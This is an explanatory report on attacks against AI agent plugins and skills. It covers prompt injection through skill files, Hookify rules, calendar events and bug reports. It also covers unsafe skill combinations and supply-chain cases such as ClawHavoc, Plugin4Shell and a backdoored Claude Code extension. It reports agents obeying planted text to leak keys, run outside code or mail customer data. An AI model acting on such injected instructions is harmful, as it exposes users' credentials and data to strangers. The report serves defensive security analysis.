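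The 446 flaws and the scanner results don't measure how dangerous OpenClaw is compared with other runtimes. The count includes only flaws that people found, reported and fixed in one heavily scrutinised project, and a runtime with fewer advisories may have had fewer people looking for flaws. The categories also don't separate flaws that a plugin could trigger from the rest.

The scanners also did worst on flaws in code that looks correct unless you know what the developer intended, such as a list of forbidden commands that lacks an entry. Of 16 such flaws, the new Semgrep rules flagged 37.5% and the new CodeQL rules flagged 50%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the others requires information that isn't in the code, such as a written specification of what the list should contain.

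## How can a plugin's text misdirect the agent?

A plugin that contains no code can still do harm, because the model reads its text and acts on it with whatever tools the agent has. If the agent has a shell, a skill with no script can direct it to copy a private key. Hostile text can also come from someone other than the plugin's author, through a web page or calendar invitation that the plugin fetches. Some plugins are harmless until a user installs them alongside others.

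### Instruction and data in one context

Skill files, tool descriptions and tool results enter the context at different times, but all reach the model as text. When the deployment assistant checks a release, the context holds the engineer's request, the team's release procedure, the health-check tool's description and the platform's reply. The model should follow the procedure and treat the reply only as information. If the reply includes an error message that is worded like an order, the model has to work out for itself that nobody with authority over it wrote that message.

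Database programmers solved a similar problem. A program that looks up a customer can send the query and the customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the query, whatever the customer typed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills have no such separation. The skill author's instructions and the material a skill fetches are both natural language in the same context, so the runtime has no basis for refusing to act on fetched text. MCP does slightly better, because the model fills in separate fields when it calls a tool, but the tool's description and result are still text.

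Model makers try to compensate with role labels like the ones in Codex. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), early models learned to follow instructions but not to choose which ones to ignore. Makers now train models on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks tool results below both developers and users, and only this training makes a model follow the labels.

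In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of the labels. They built a "role probe", a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They trained the probe on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so that it would learn only the effect of the labels.

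They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the reasoning the model writes for itself before it answers. The probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when all the labels were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. The model classified the source of the text by its style, and the labels had almost no effect. In a similar test, text that sounded like a user but was labelled as a tool result still registered mostly as user text.

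This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary command in a web page, however, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, a small open model where it succeeded 26% of the time. Attacks that imitated the style of a more trusted source succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have memorised what common attacks look like but have not learned to recognise where text comes from. Their tests used models up to the GPT-5 family, so the percentages may be out of date, but the explanation fits much of the evidence on plugins.

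### A plugin written to mislead

Abutbul (2026) demonstrated an attack on Claude Code in *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, written for Prompt Security, which SentinelOne owns. In the attack, a developer adds an unofficial marketplace hosted in a public repository and installs a plugin called "Python Dependency Helper", whose README promises to keep libraries pinned and secure.

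The developer then asks Claude to add httpx, a Python library for making web requests, and to show how to call an outside service. Claude hands the installation to the plugin's skill, which bypasses the official package index and fetches an altered copy of httpx from a source the attacker controls. The skill also changes the project's dependency list so that later installations get the same copy. Claude treats the installation as normal and writes the example code, which works. The developer sees only routine messages about installing httpx and updating a file, but the altered library could copy environment variables or watch the program's outgoing requests.

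Abutbul calls this "compromised automation" rather than prompt manipulation. He is right that the model obeyed no hidden command and that the installation routine did the damage. But the plugin's text mattered too, because the model gave the plugin the job after reading that it was the right tool for dependencies. Removing the plugin may not clean the project, because the dependency list has also changed. A colleague who installs from that list could get the altered library without ever having used the plugin. Abutbul gives no model version or success rate, so his demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

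An author can also mislead the agent through the skill's description. The description loads in every session, even if the skill never runs, so Li and colleagues argue that a reviewer who studies the body of SKILL.md and skims the description has focused on the part that matters less. Pluto Security notes that a description claiming the skill suits every request could influence which tools the model picks for the rest of the session. Nothing checks the description against what the body tells the agent to do.

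The "allowed tools" field that an author can add at the top of a skill is also easy to mistake for a restriction. According to Pluto, Claude Code approves the listed tools in advance, so the user gets no prompt, and doesn't prevent the skill from using others. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same models, ignores the field.

#### Disguise matters more than hostility

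Current models reject crude versions of these attacks. *SkillJect* (2026) tested skills with openly malicious instructions in SKILL.md on four models in Claude Code, and none of the attacks succeeded. The same approach also failed in OpenClaw. Skills that disguised their purpose sometimes succeeded, including against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the four.

Disguise works partly because the harm of an instruction can depend on the situation. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark built around 23 skills, has 30 instructions that an agent should never follow and 41 whose harm depends on the situation. For example, an instruction to copy the project folder to an outside server belongs in a backup skill if the company owns the server, but is theft if a stranger owns it. Refusing every such instruction would block legitimate backups, while following them all would let attackers steal files.

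A filter faces the same difficulty. It could recognise a planted instruction only by comparing it with what the skill is supposed to do, and Li and colleagues consider the short description too vague for that comparison. In its security advice for Claude Code plugin maintainers, Red Hat (2026) calls prompt injection through skill files the most dangerous attack route and says it "has no automated defense".

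#### The wider set of threats

Li and colleagues place prompt injection in a taxonomy of 19 scenarios, grouped into seven classes and three layers. They drew the scenarios from published attacks and their own analysis of how skills work, and they mark the ones nobody has reported yet.

| Layer | Class | Scenarios | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and trust | Supply chain compromise | 5 | An attacker gives a skill a name close to a popular one |
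| Delivery and trust | Consent abuse | 3 | An author changes a skill after users have approved it |
| Runtime attack | Prompt injection | 2 | SKILL.md contains hostile instructions, or the skill fetches a page that does |
| Runtime attack | Code execution | 3 | The model runs a bundled script and sees only its output |
| Runtime attack | Data theft | 3 | A skill directs the agent to read keys and send them away |
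| Lasting or spreading harm | Persistence | 2 | A skill adds text to a file the agent reads in every session |
| Lasting or spreading harm | Spread between agents | 1 | A misled agent passes the instructions to another agent |

The httpx demonstration falls mainly under code execution, though it depends on the misplaced trust that the "consent abuse" class describes.

Li and colleagues also judge that nine of the scenarios can be fixed without changing the skill specification and that eight need a change to it. They have no solution for the other two, which are hostile text that an author writes into SKILL.md and copies of a skill that remain after a marketplace removes it.

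A skill can direct the agent to add lines to the project's CLAUDE.md, and in later sessions the model can't tell which lines the user wrote. Uninstalling the skill doesn't remove the added lines, so the user has to check the file as well.

### An honest plugin that passes on hostile text

Hookify, the Anthropic plugin that Pluto Security reported, is meant to make Claude Code safer. Users describe a behaviour they want to prevent, such as a destructive shell command or a password written into code, and Hookify turns the description into a hook. Anthropic's *Hookify* page lists 60,376 installations and says that rule changes take effect immediately, without a restart.

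Each rule is a small text file in the project's .claude folder. According to Anthropic's *Writing Hookify Rules*, the top of the file sets the event and pattern that trigger the rule, and the rest is the message to show Claude. Whoever writes the file therefore controls what the model reads and when.

Pluto Security realised that a stranger could write the rules Hookify reads. Anyone who publishes a project can include a rule file in it, and Hookify will read that file when a user with the plugin opens the project. According to Pluto, Hookify then passes the text to the model through the hook system's trusted channel for system messages, so the model receives a stranger's text with a label meant for text from a source with authority.

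Pluto tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with five messages written to look like ordinary project conventions. The model followed all five and never flagged one as a possible injection. It printed environment variables and read .env.local, a file where developers commonly keep secrets for their own machine.

The test is good evidence that this route works, but five attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would. Even in random trials, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. These attempts also weren't random, because Pluto wrote the messages and presumably tried to make them convincing.

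#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic closed Pluto's report on the grounds that the user had accepted the folder, which it treats as the security boundary. A good argument for this position is that an accepted project can already define hooks that run shell commands, so an attacker who controls the folder doesn't need to persuade the model of anything.

The argument is weaker for a careful user. A developer who checks a project for hooks will look for commands in the settings file, and may not think to read a text file that resembles project notes. Claude Code also remembers which projects the user has trusted. If another contributor adds a rule file in a later update, the user has probably already accepted the folder, so the new rule takes effect at once.

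GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) records a different decision, an OpenClaw advisory from April about messages that outside services send to wake the agent. OpenClaw had been putting these messages into its trusted system channel, when they should have entered the context as untrusted events. It classed this as a vulnerability even though the sender had to be authenticated. OpenClaw therefore distinguishes permission to contact the agent from permission to instruct it with the system's authority. Hookify would be safer with the same distinction, since its rules could still warn the model through a channel with less authority.

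Anthropic has accepted some reports of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Koi Security found three of Anthropic's official extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, open to prompt injection. Anthropic's disclosure programme verified Koi's report as high severity, with a score of 8.9 out of 10. Web content can trigger that attack, whereas with Hookify the hostile text comes from a folder the user has agreed to trust.

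#### Whether newer models change the result

Pluto promised a fuller technical account of the Hookify finding, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a newer model or a later version of the plugin. Newer models may recognise more of these messages as attacks, but planted text can still steer them. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports steering Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with text hidden in a code library, without any plugin.

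Better models may also help less here than elsewhere. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the model ignored a correct label, but with Hookify the label is misleading, so a model that followed labels perfectly would give the stranger's text more weight. A change to Hookify or Claude Code would address this more directly than further training.

Hookify's reliance on project files is unusual, but the main purpose of many plugins is to fetch text written by strangers. Pluto's research team, led by Perkal, found that a scraped page could trigger a second, unrequested Apify action through the official MCP connector of Apify, a web-scraping service. The action ran under the user's login. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises plugin authors to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, check every input, even when the model supplied it, and require a person to confirm any irreversible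 action.

### Honest plugins that are unsafe together

Willison, the developer who wrote about ChatGPT plugins in 2023, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs all three. A user can accidentally give an agent all three by installing plugins that each provide only one.

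Suppose the engineer installs three more plugins for her team's agent, none of them malicious:

| Plugin | Private data | Text from strangers | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, which looks up accounts | Yes | No, only staff can edit the records | No |
| Bug reports, which reads a public issue tracker | No, the reports are public | Yes, anyone can file one | No |
| Mail, which sends messages but can't read the inbox | No | No | Yes |

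An attack could then go like this:

1. A stranger files a bug report that includes a request for some customers' details, worded like a normal support procedure.
2. The engineer asks the agent to work through the new reports.
3. The model reads the report and mistakes the request for part of its job.
4. It looks up the customers, and their details enter the context.
5. It mails the details to an address given in the report.

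Every plugin worked as its author intended, and a reviewer who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The leak of customer records depended on having all of them together. Without the mail plugin, the model might still look up the customers, but only the engineer would see the result. Without the bug reports, the stranger would have no way to reach the model. Without the customer records, the stranger might still get the agent to send mail in the company's name, but the agent would have little private information to include beyond what is in the session.

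This reasoning holds only if the agent has no tools besides its plugins. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell can already read private files and contact other computers, so a single plugin that reads strangers' text gives it all three abilities.

Stolen data can also leave by a route that is hard to spot. Pluto describes a case from January 2026 in which the security company PromptArmor hid an instruction in white text in a Word document. Anthropic's Cowork agent read the document and uploaded the user's files to an account that the attacker controlled. The upload went through Anthropic's own web address, which Cowork's network restrictions allowed. A list of permitted addresses doesn't prevent such a theft if an attacker can have an account at one of them.

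#### The LayerX calendar case

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that needs only two connectors, one that reads Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that can run code on the user's computer. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install with one click, and they run on the user's computer without a sandbox.

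The researchers put instructions in a calendar event without hiding them. The user then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude treated this as a reason to follow the event's instructions and used Desktop Commander to run outside code on the user's machine, with no confirmation prompt. Desktop Commander can read files and contact the network, so it provided both access to private data and a way to send that data out, while the calendar provided the stranger's text.

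LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it at that time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic told LayerX the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because Claude Desktop's MCP support is a local development tool and users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the targeted user must have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, which explains why LayerX saw no confirmation prompt.

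Anthropic's conditions do limit the attack considerably. A user who keeps the prompts on would have a chance to stop it, and a user without a code-running extension isn't exposed in this way. The figure of 10,000 users is therefore probably much higher than the number who had both connectors and had turned off the prompts. Roy Paz, LayerX's lead researcher on the case, assigned the severity score himself. One dangerous pairing isn't enough to justify LayerX's advice not to use MCP connectors at all on systems where security matters.

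But Anthropic's reply doesn't answer LayerX's main objection. The user gave permission to each tool separately, and the harm came from passing the output of one to the other. Someone who allows Claude to read her calendar and to run code has not obviously agreed to let anyone who can send her an invitation choose what code it runs. LayerX argues that Claude should ask for consent at least once before it passes calendar data to a tool that runs code. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude doesn't need to ask, because the two permissions are sufficient.

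#### How common unsafe combinations are

Several groups have reproduced this pattern with skills. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a Hermes agent with one skill that reads Outlook mail and another that sends mail to any address. An attacker sent an email asking the agent to compile messages about an audit and send them on, and the agent did so. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test with the same email and user request, the agent refused.

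In that test the attacker knew which skills were installed and named one in the email. *CompoSkill* (2026) shows that an attack can work without this knowledge. During a compliance check, an agent found a web search result containing a planted request to send the latest configuration, in a standard format, to an outside audit team. The request named no skill or tool, but the agent chose three of its skills to read the configuration, which included database passwords, format the report and email it. A security scanner had rated all three skills safe. In the runtime Nanobot, the success rate of such attacks usually peaked with chains of three skills and then fell, because each extra step could go wrong.

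Skills can combine to cause harm without calling each other. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives the example of a backup skill that leaves credentials in a shared cache and a debugging skill that later publishes the cache's contents. Instructions on an attacker's web page can get the agent to run one after the other.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to estimate how many real skills are dangerous in pairs. Their scanner used text patterns to label 1,520 skills from ClawHub with abilities such as reading files or contacting the network. They defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. The scanner flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills.

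Most of those warnings were false alarms. Two language models and then a human reviewer checked a sample of 200 matches, and the weighted share that were real risks was 18.2%. From this, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the pairs are dangerous, and at most 6.8%. At 4%, about 8,600 dangerous pairs would be missed by a scanner that examines one skill at a time. The estimate assumes that the agent can use every installed skill in the same session. It also counts all possible pairs, though few users will have installed any particular pair.

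The researchers also tested whether models would use such a pair when someone asked them directly to download a file and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and then ran the file in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model the same request and varied only the installed skills. It complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when no skills were installed. Removing a skill stopped the attack in the Outlook test because that attacker needed a particular way to send mail, whereas downloading and running a file takes only the shell that coding agents already have. Removing one plugin from a dangerous pair therefore protects the user only if the agent has no other tool that can do the same job.

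## How do harmful plugins reach users?

A plugin's author publishes it, a reviewer may examine it, a marketplace lists it, the user installs it, and the runtime fetches later versions. Someone else may also take over the plugin from its author. An attacker can exploit any of these steps, sometimes to attack people who chose a reputable plugin and were careful afterwards.

Much of the evidence is about extensions for code editors. Their marketplaces are older than those for agent plugins but work in much the same way, and several of the editors, including Cursor, have a built-in agent.

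| Point on the path | Who controls it | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whoever holds the author's publishing key | Publish as an ordinary author, or steal another author's key |
| Review | The marketplace | Submit a harmless version and change it later |
| Listing | The marketplace, through its search and naming rules | Imitate a known plugin, or rank above it |
| Installation | The user, or a program acting for her | Claim a name that people or programs will look for |
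| Update | The author and the marketplace | Send harmful code to people who already have the plugin |
| Change of owner | Whoever controls the repository | Take over a plugin that users already trust |

### Publication and review

The simplest method is for an attacker to publish a plugin that works as advertised, wait until it has passed review and gained users, and then turn it malicious. AIR, a company that sells protection for AI agents, tested part of this method. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR's plugin spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. The figure shows how widely an unknown author's plugin can spread, although nobody was necessarily harmed.

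Review is weakest against this method when it concentrates on the first version, as the human part of the review in Anthropic's directory does.

An attacker can also publish in someone else's name. Authors often use a publishing token, a long password that lets a program release new versions on their behalf. In 2025 the security company Wiz found that developers had accidentally left several such tokens in public repositories. Some belonged to accounts on Open VSX, a registry of editor extensions run by the Eclipse Foundation (Barbero, 2025, *Open VSX security update, October 2025*). Anyone who finds a working token can add a harmful version to the real publisher's listing, so checking the publisher's name before installing would not reveal the problem.

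### Listings that imitate a known plugin

An attacker without a token can create a second listing that resembles the real one. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes the investigation by the security company Kaspersky. The fake copied the description and logo of an extension for Solidity, a programming language for contracts that run on a blockchain. It had none of the real extension's functions and installed a program that steals browser, email and wallet data.

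A search for "solidity" on Open VSX ranked the fake extension fourth and the real one eighth, even though the real one had more downloads (61,000 against 54,000). This was probably because the ranking also took account of recent updates, and the fake had been updated 16 days more recently. After Open VSX removed the fake, another appeared under exactly the real extension's name. Its developer's name differed from the real one only in having a capital I in place of a small L, and the two letters look identical in Cursor's font. This copy appeared to have 2 million downloads, so a high count doesn't prove that a listing is genuine.

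The method was still in use a year later. Mascellino (2026), in *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, reported 77 fake extensions on Open VSX that all contacted the same web domain. Nineteen of them also collected information identifying developers' repositories and automated build systems.

#### The ClawHub campaigns

Malicious skills also appeared in large numbers on ClawHub soon after OpenClaw became popular. In early February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills there and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and other useful tools. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

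In this campaign, the attackers wrote in the skills' instructions that the user first had to install a missing "prerequisite". On Macs, this was a program that steals passwords and wallet data. The attackers didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw, because a trusting user, or an agent with a shell, would install the program for them. The program was also stored outside the skill, so someone who checked only the skill's own files for malicious code could miss it.

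### Names that nobody had claimed

An attacker's job is even easier when the real maker has no listing to compare with the fake. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) describes one case from the same weeks, when OpenClaw was called Moltbot (and, shortly before, Clawdbot). On 27 January 2026, a user named "clawdbot" published a "ClawdBot Agent" extension on Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code, though the project had no VS Code extension of its own. The fake ran every time the editor started and installed a genuine remote desktop program, set up in advance to connect to the attacker. Microsoft has since removed the extension.

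Programs can also direct users to unclaimed names. Microsoft's terms bar Cursor, Windsurf and other editors based on VS Code's open-source code from using its marketplace, so they rely on Open VSX. But they inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, and Koi found that many of those extensions didn't exist on Open VSX. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae all recommended missing extensions. Anyone who registered one of the missing names could have had the editor recommend a harmful extension.

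*Flawed extension scanning*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a possible real case. The user had an extension for saving checkpoints in an old installation of VS Code. Someone else had claimed its name on Open VSX, and Cursor installed the impostor when it automatically transferred the user's extensions. The user examined the disguised code and concluded that it sent data to an outside address. This is one person's account, and a language model helped with the analysis, but the events match the weakness Koi identified.

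A registry can block a name after attackers have used it, but this also keeps out the legitimate owner. In August 2026, Open VSX removed three names from its list of malicious extensions because the publishers whom the malware had impersonated wanted to claim them (Gooding, 2026, *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign*).

### What a pin does

Pinning is meant to protect users from changes made to a plugin after it passes review. Git, the version-control system that most plugin authors use, gives every commit a hash, normally 40 characters long, calculated from the commit's contents and history. Changing one letter in one file produces a different hash, so the hash identifies one exact version of the code. A version number doesn't, because the author can reuse it. A branch, which is a named line of work, doesn't either, because it moves forward with each new commit.

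Accounts differ on whether Claude Code plugins can be pinned to a specific version, probably because the marketplace's owner sets the pin. According to Anthropic's documentation, the owner can list a plugin's repository with the full hash of the commit to install, and Claude Code should then install that commit for everyone who uses the marketplace. Users can tie a marketplace to a branch or a tag (a label for one commit, which the marketplace's owner can move), but not to a hash. The owner can therefore still change the list and its pins.

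A company can control its pins by running its own marketplace. It would list the deployment assistant with the hash of the commit that company staff reviewed, and change the hash only after they review a new version. Pins don't cover remote servers or packages downloaded at startup, and in 2026 they turned out to have a flaw even for the plugin's own files.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the affected companies in June and made it public in September under the name Plugin4Shell. It affected the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. In all four, someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give users different code from the version the marketplace had pinned. AIR built working attacks against each agent.

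Suppose the company's marketplace pins the deployment assistant to a reviewed commit. The flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot worked like this:

1. The agent reads the hash from the marketplace's list and asks git for the code under that name.
2. Git also lets people name branches. An attacker who controls the repository has given a branch the same 40 characters as its name.
3. Git can resolve the name to the attacker's branch instead of the reviewed commit.
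4. The agent sees that git reported no error, assumes it has the right code and loads the plugin.

The agent used the hash only as a name for the code it requested, and an attacker can reuse a name. A hash provides security only when the agent compares it with what it downloaded. The attacker's commit has different contents and therefore a different hash, so an agent that checked the commit's hash after the download would have noticed the swap. Gemini CLI fetched the code by a different method, but IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* notes that it also lacked this check.

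#### Why automatic updates made it worse

An attacker's swap can also reach people who installed the plugin before the swap was prepared, because updating a plugin runs the same download step. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default.

An attacker could therefore release a harmless new version and wait for the marketplace to approve it and change the pin. Each agent with the plugin would then fetch the new version by its hash and could receive the attacker's branch instead, even though the reviewers had seen only harmless code. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the user wouldn't have to click anything.

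#### Who was exposed

The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only where the hosting service allows a branch name that looks like a hash. Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow such names, but GitHub forbids them, so a plugin whose repository is on GitHub was not open to this version of the attack. AIR is therefore too broad in describing everyone who installs marketplace plugins in a major coding agent as exposed.

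The known attacks are also AIR's own demonstrations, and AIR has a commercial interest because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products after AIR reported the flaw, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from AIR.

#### How the four makers responded

| Agent | Maker's response | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
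| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Update to that version or a later one |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Update to that version or a later one |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published | Check for a later fix; avoid plugins hosted outside GitHub until then |
| Gemini CLI | Google has deprecated the product and plans no fix | Move to another agent |

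Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on 6 October, gives the same two version numbers for Claude Code and Codex.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, answered that its platform prevents people from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. That is true and protects most Copilot users in practice. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere, where GitHub's rule doesn't apply. They have the better argument, because Copilot can run a simple check on the commit wherever it came from. A marketplace can't run this check for the agent, because the wrong code arrives on the user's computer after the marketplace's part in the installation is over.

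Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't have the pinning system that Plugin4Shell bypasses. Switching avoids the flaw, but Antigravity also lacks the protection that pins are supposed to give. Anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI remains exposed indefinitely.

### Plugins that change hands

An attacker can take over a plugin that already has users instead of building a new one's reputation. They may volunteer to maintain the project, steal the maintainer's account, or register an account name the maintainer has abandoned. The repository's address can stay the same, so users' agents keep fetching from it.

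According to Help Net Security, AIR's SkillJacking research found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents, an average of about 145 per skill. One developer may run several agents, so the number of people reached may be lower. These figures also don't measure how many of the skills harmed anyone after the takeover.

A working pin is a good defence here, because the new owner can add commits but can't alter the reviewed one. A user whose plugin follows the repository's latest version receives whatever the new owner publishes next.

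AIR argues that SkillJacking and Plugin4Shell together prove the whole attack chain, from seizing a trusted plugin to getting past the pin. Evidence supports each half, but AIR demonstrated them separately. The combined attack also has a narrower reach than the two figures suggest. Most of the 925 skills are probably on GitHub, and the branch-name attack wouldn't work on them while they stay there.

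### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's own marketplace distributed a harmful copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Developers were installing the agent itself in their editor, not adding a plugin to it, so Claude Code's protections against harmful plugins, such as the trust dialog and the pins in its plugin marketplace, didn't apply. The attack still belongs with the others because the harmful code spread through a marketplace under a trusted name, partly through updates.

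#### What happened

The extension was available for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Cursor's *Security notice* states that at most 5,000 users were affected and that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version. Some reports present this upper limit as the number infected.

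OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the package differed from the normal one in a single file, where someone had added 66 lines before the genuine code. These lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The real Claude Code then started as usual, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The added code tried to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, opened a connection to the attacker's server, and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent the attacker details such as the user name, the computer's name and the email address used for git.

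Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* adds that the code sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. The attacker could still have used the names to identify which computers held valuable credentials.

The remote login probably failed on most machines, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights that the extension usually lacked, and a faulty check often skipped that step on Macs. Macs that already had remote login switched on were still open to the attacker. Cursor worked with the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

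#### Which versions and which marketplace

Early reports mention only version 2.1.313, as did Cursor's first notice. Cursor later added 2.1.312 to the notice, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), so developers should treat both versions as harmful. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* gives 2.1.314 as the clean version.

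The reports also disagree about the source. OpenSourceMalware said the copy it analysed came from Open VSX, and Phorion, the security company that spotted the package, named the same source. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputes that the Open VSX version was compromised. Some confusion would be natural, because Open VSX became the default source for Cursor's marketplace in 2025.

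The evidence that Cursor's marketplace served the package is much stronger. Cursor acknowledged the incident, removed the extension, shut down the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service before reopening it. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) and Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also place the package there. Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm, and Anthropic told Microsoft that its systems had not been breached. It remains unconfirmed whether the package was published on Open VSX, but a developer who installed either version from there should check their computer too.

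Cursor hasn't explained how the attacker got in. Replacing its keys and rebuilding the marketplace would make sense if it suspected a breach of its own publishing system, but both steps are also ordinary precautions.

#### What affected users need to do

Uninstalling the extension isn't enough, because the code left separate scripts that keep running. Cursor advises users to look for a key labelled "svc-telemetry" in the file that lists the SSH keys allowed to log in. It recommends disconnecting an affected computer from the network, running its clean-up scripts, and rebuilding the system if any doubt remains. Users should also replace every credential the computer could reach, using a different machine that they trust.

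Sharma notes that this was the official extension's listing in Cursor's marketplace, so a careful user had no impersonation to spot. He adds that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without a person making the decision.

Cursor removed the extension within hours, so a developer who waited a day before accepting new versions would have avoided it. Waiting would also have delayed the fix for Plugin4Shell by a day, but Anthropic had released that fix before AIR made the flaw public.

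## How many plugins are harmful, and can scanning find them?

Published estimates of the share of harmful skills range from about 0.1% to nearly half. The lowest estimates count skills that researchers judged to be malicious, meaning that the author intended to harm the user. The highest estimates count skills that set off an automatic warning. Estimates in between count vulnerable skills, whose authors made a mistake that someone else could exploit.

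### Counts of malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two community catalogues that index skills hosted on GitHub. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects keys and sends data out. A language model also read the instructions for hidden or coercive directions. This flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.
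2. They ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated container, with a limit of 60 seconds and fake keys planted as bait. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers reviewed the logs and code of those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

The catalogues have since removed all 157 skills. This supports the result only weakly, because a catalogue loses little by removing a skill that security researchers have reported. One publisher published 85 of the 157, and those 85 imitated well-known brands and shared a template.

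The count of 157 may be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the same skills and assessed separately whether each skill's author meant harm and whether the skill could cause it. They confirmed 95 as malicious and judged 34 harmless. The other 28 were risky without bad intent or too ambiguous to classify.

The 0.16% figure could also be far too low. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that they had flagged but not confirmed, and concluded that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that their short runs hadn't set off. If the same were true of all 4,130, and every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious, the malicious share of the whole collection would be about 4%. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that most of the unconfirmed skills that behaved suspiciously were harmless tools, such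 as credential managers. The 0.16% is best read as the share of skills for which there is direct evidence of malice.

The rates found on ClawHub are much higher. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Excluding the 335 that belonged to the ClawHavoc campaign leaves 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the figure from the other catalogues. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or 1.9%.

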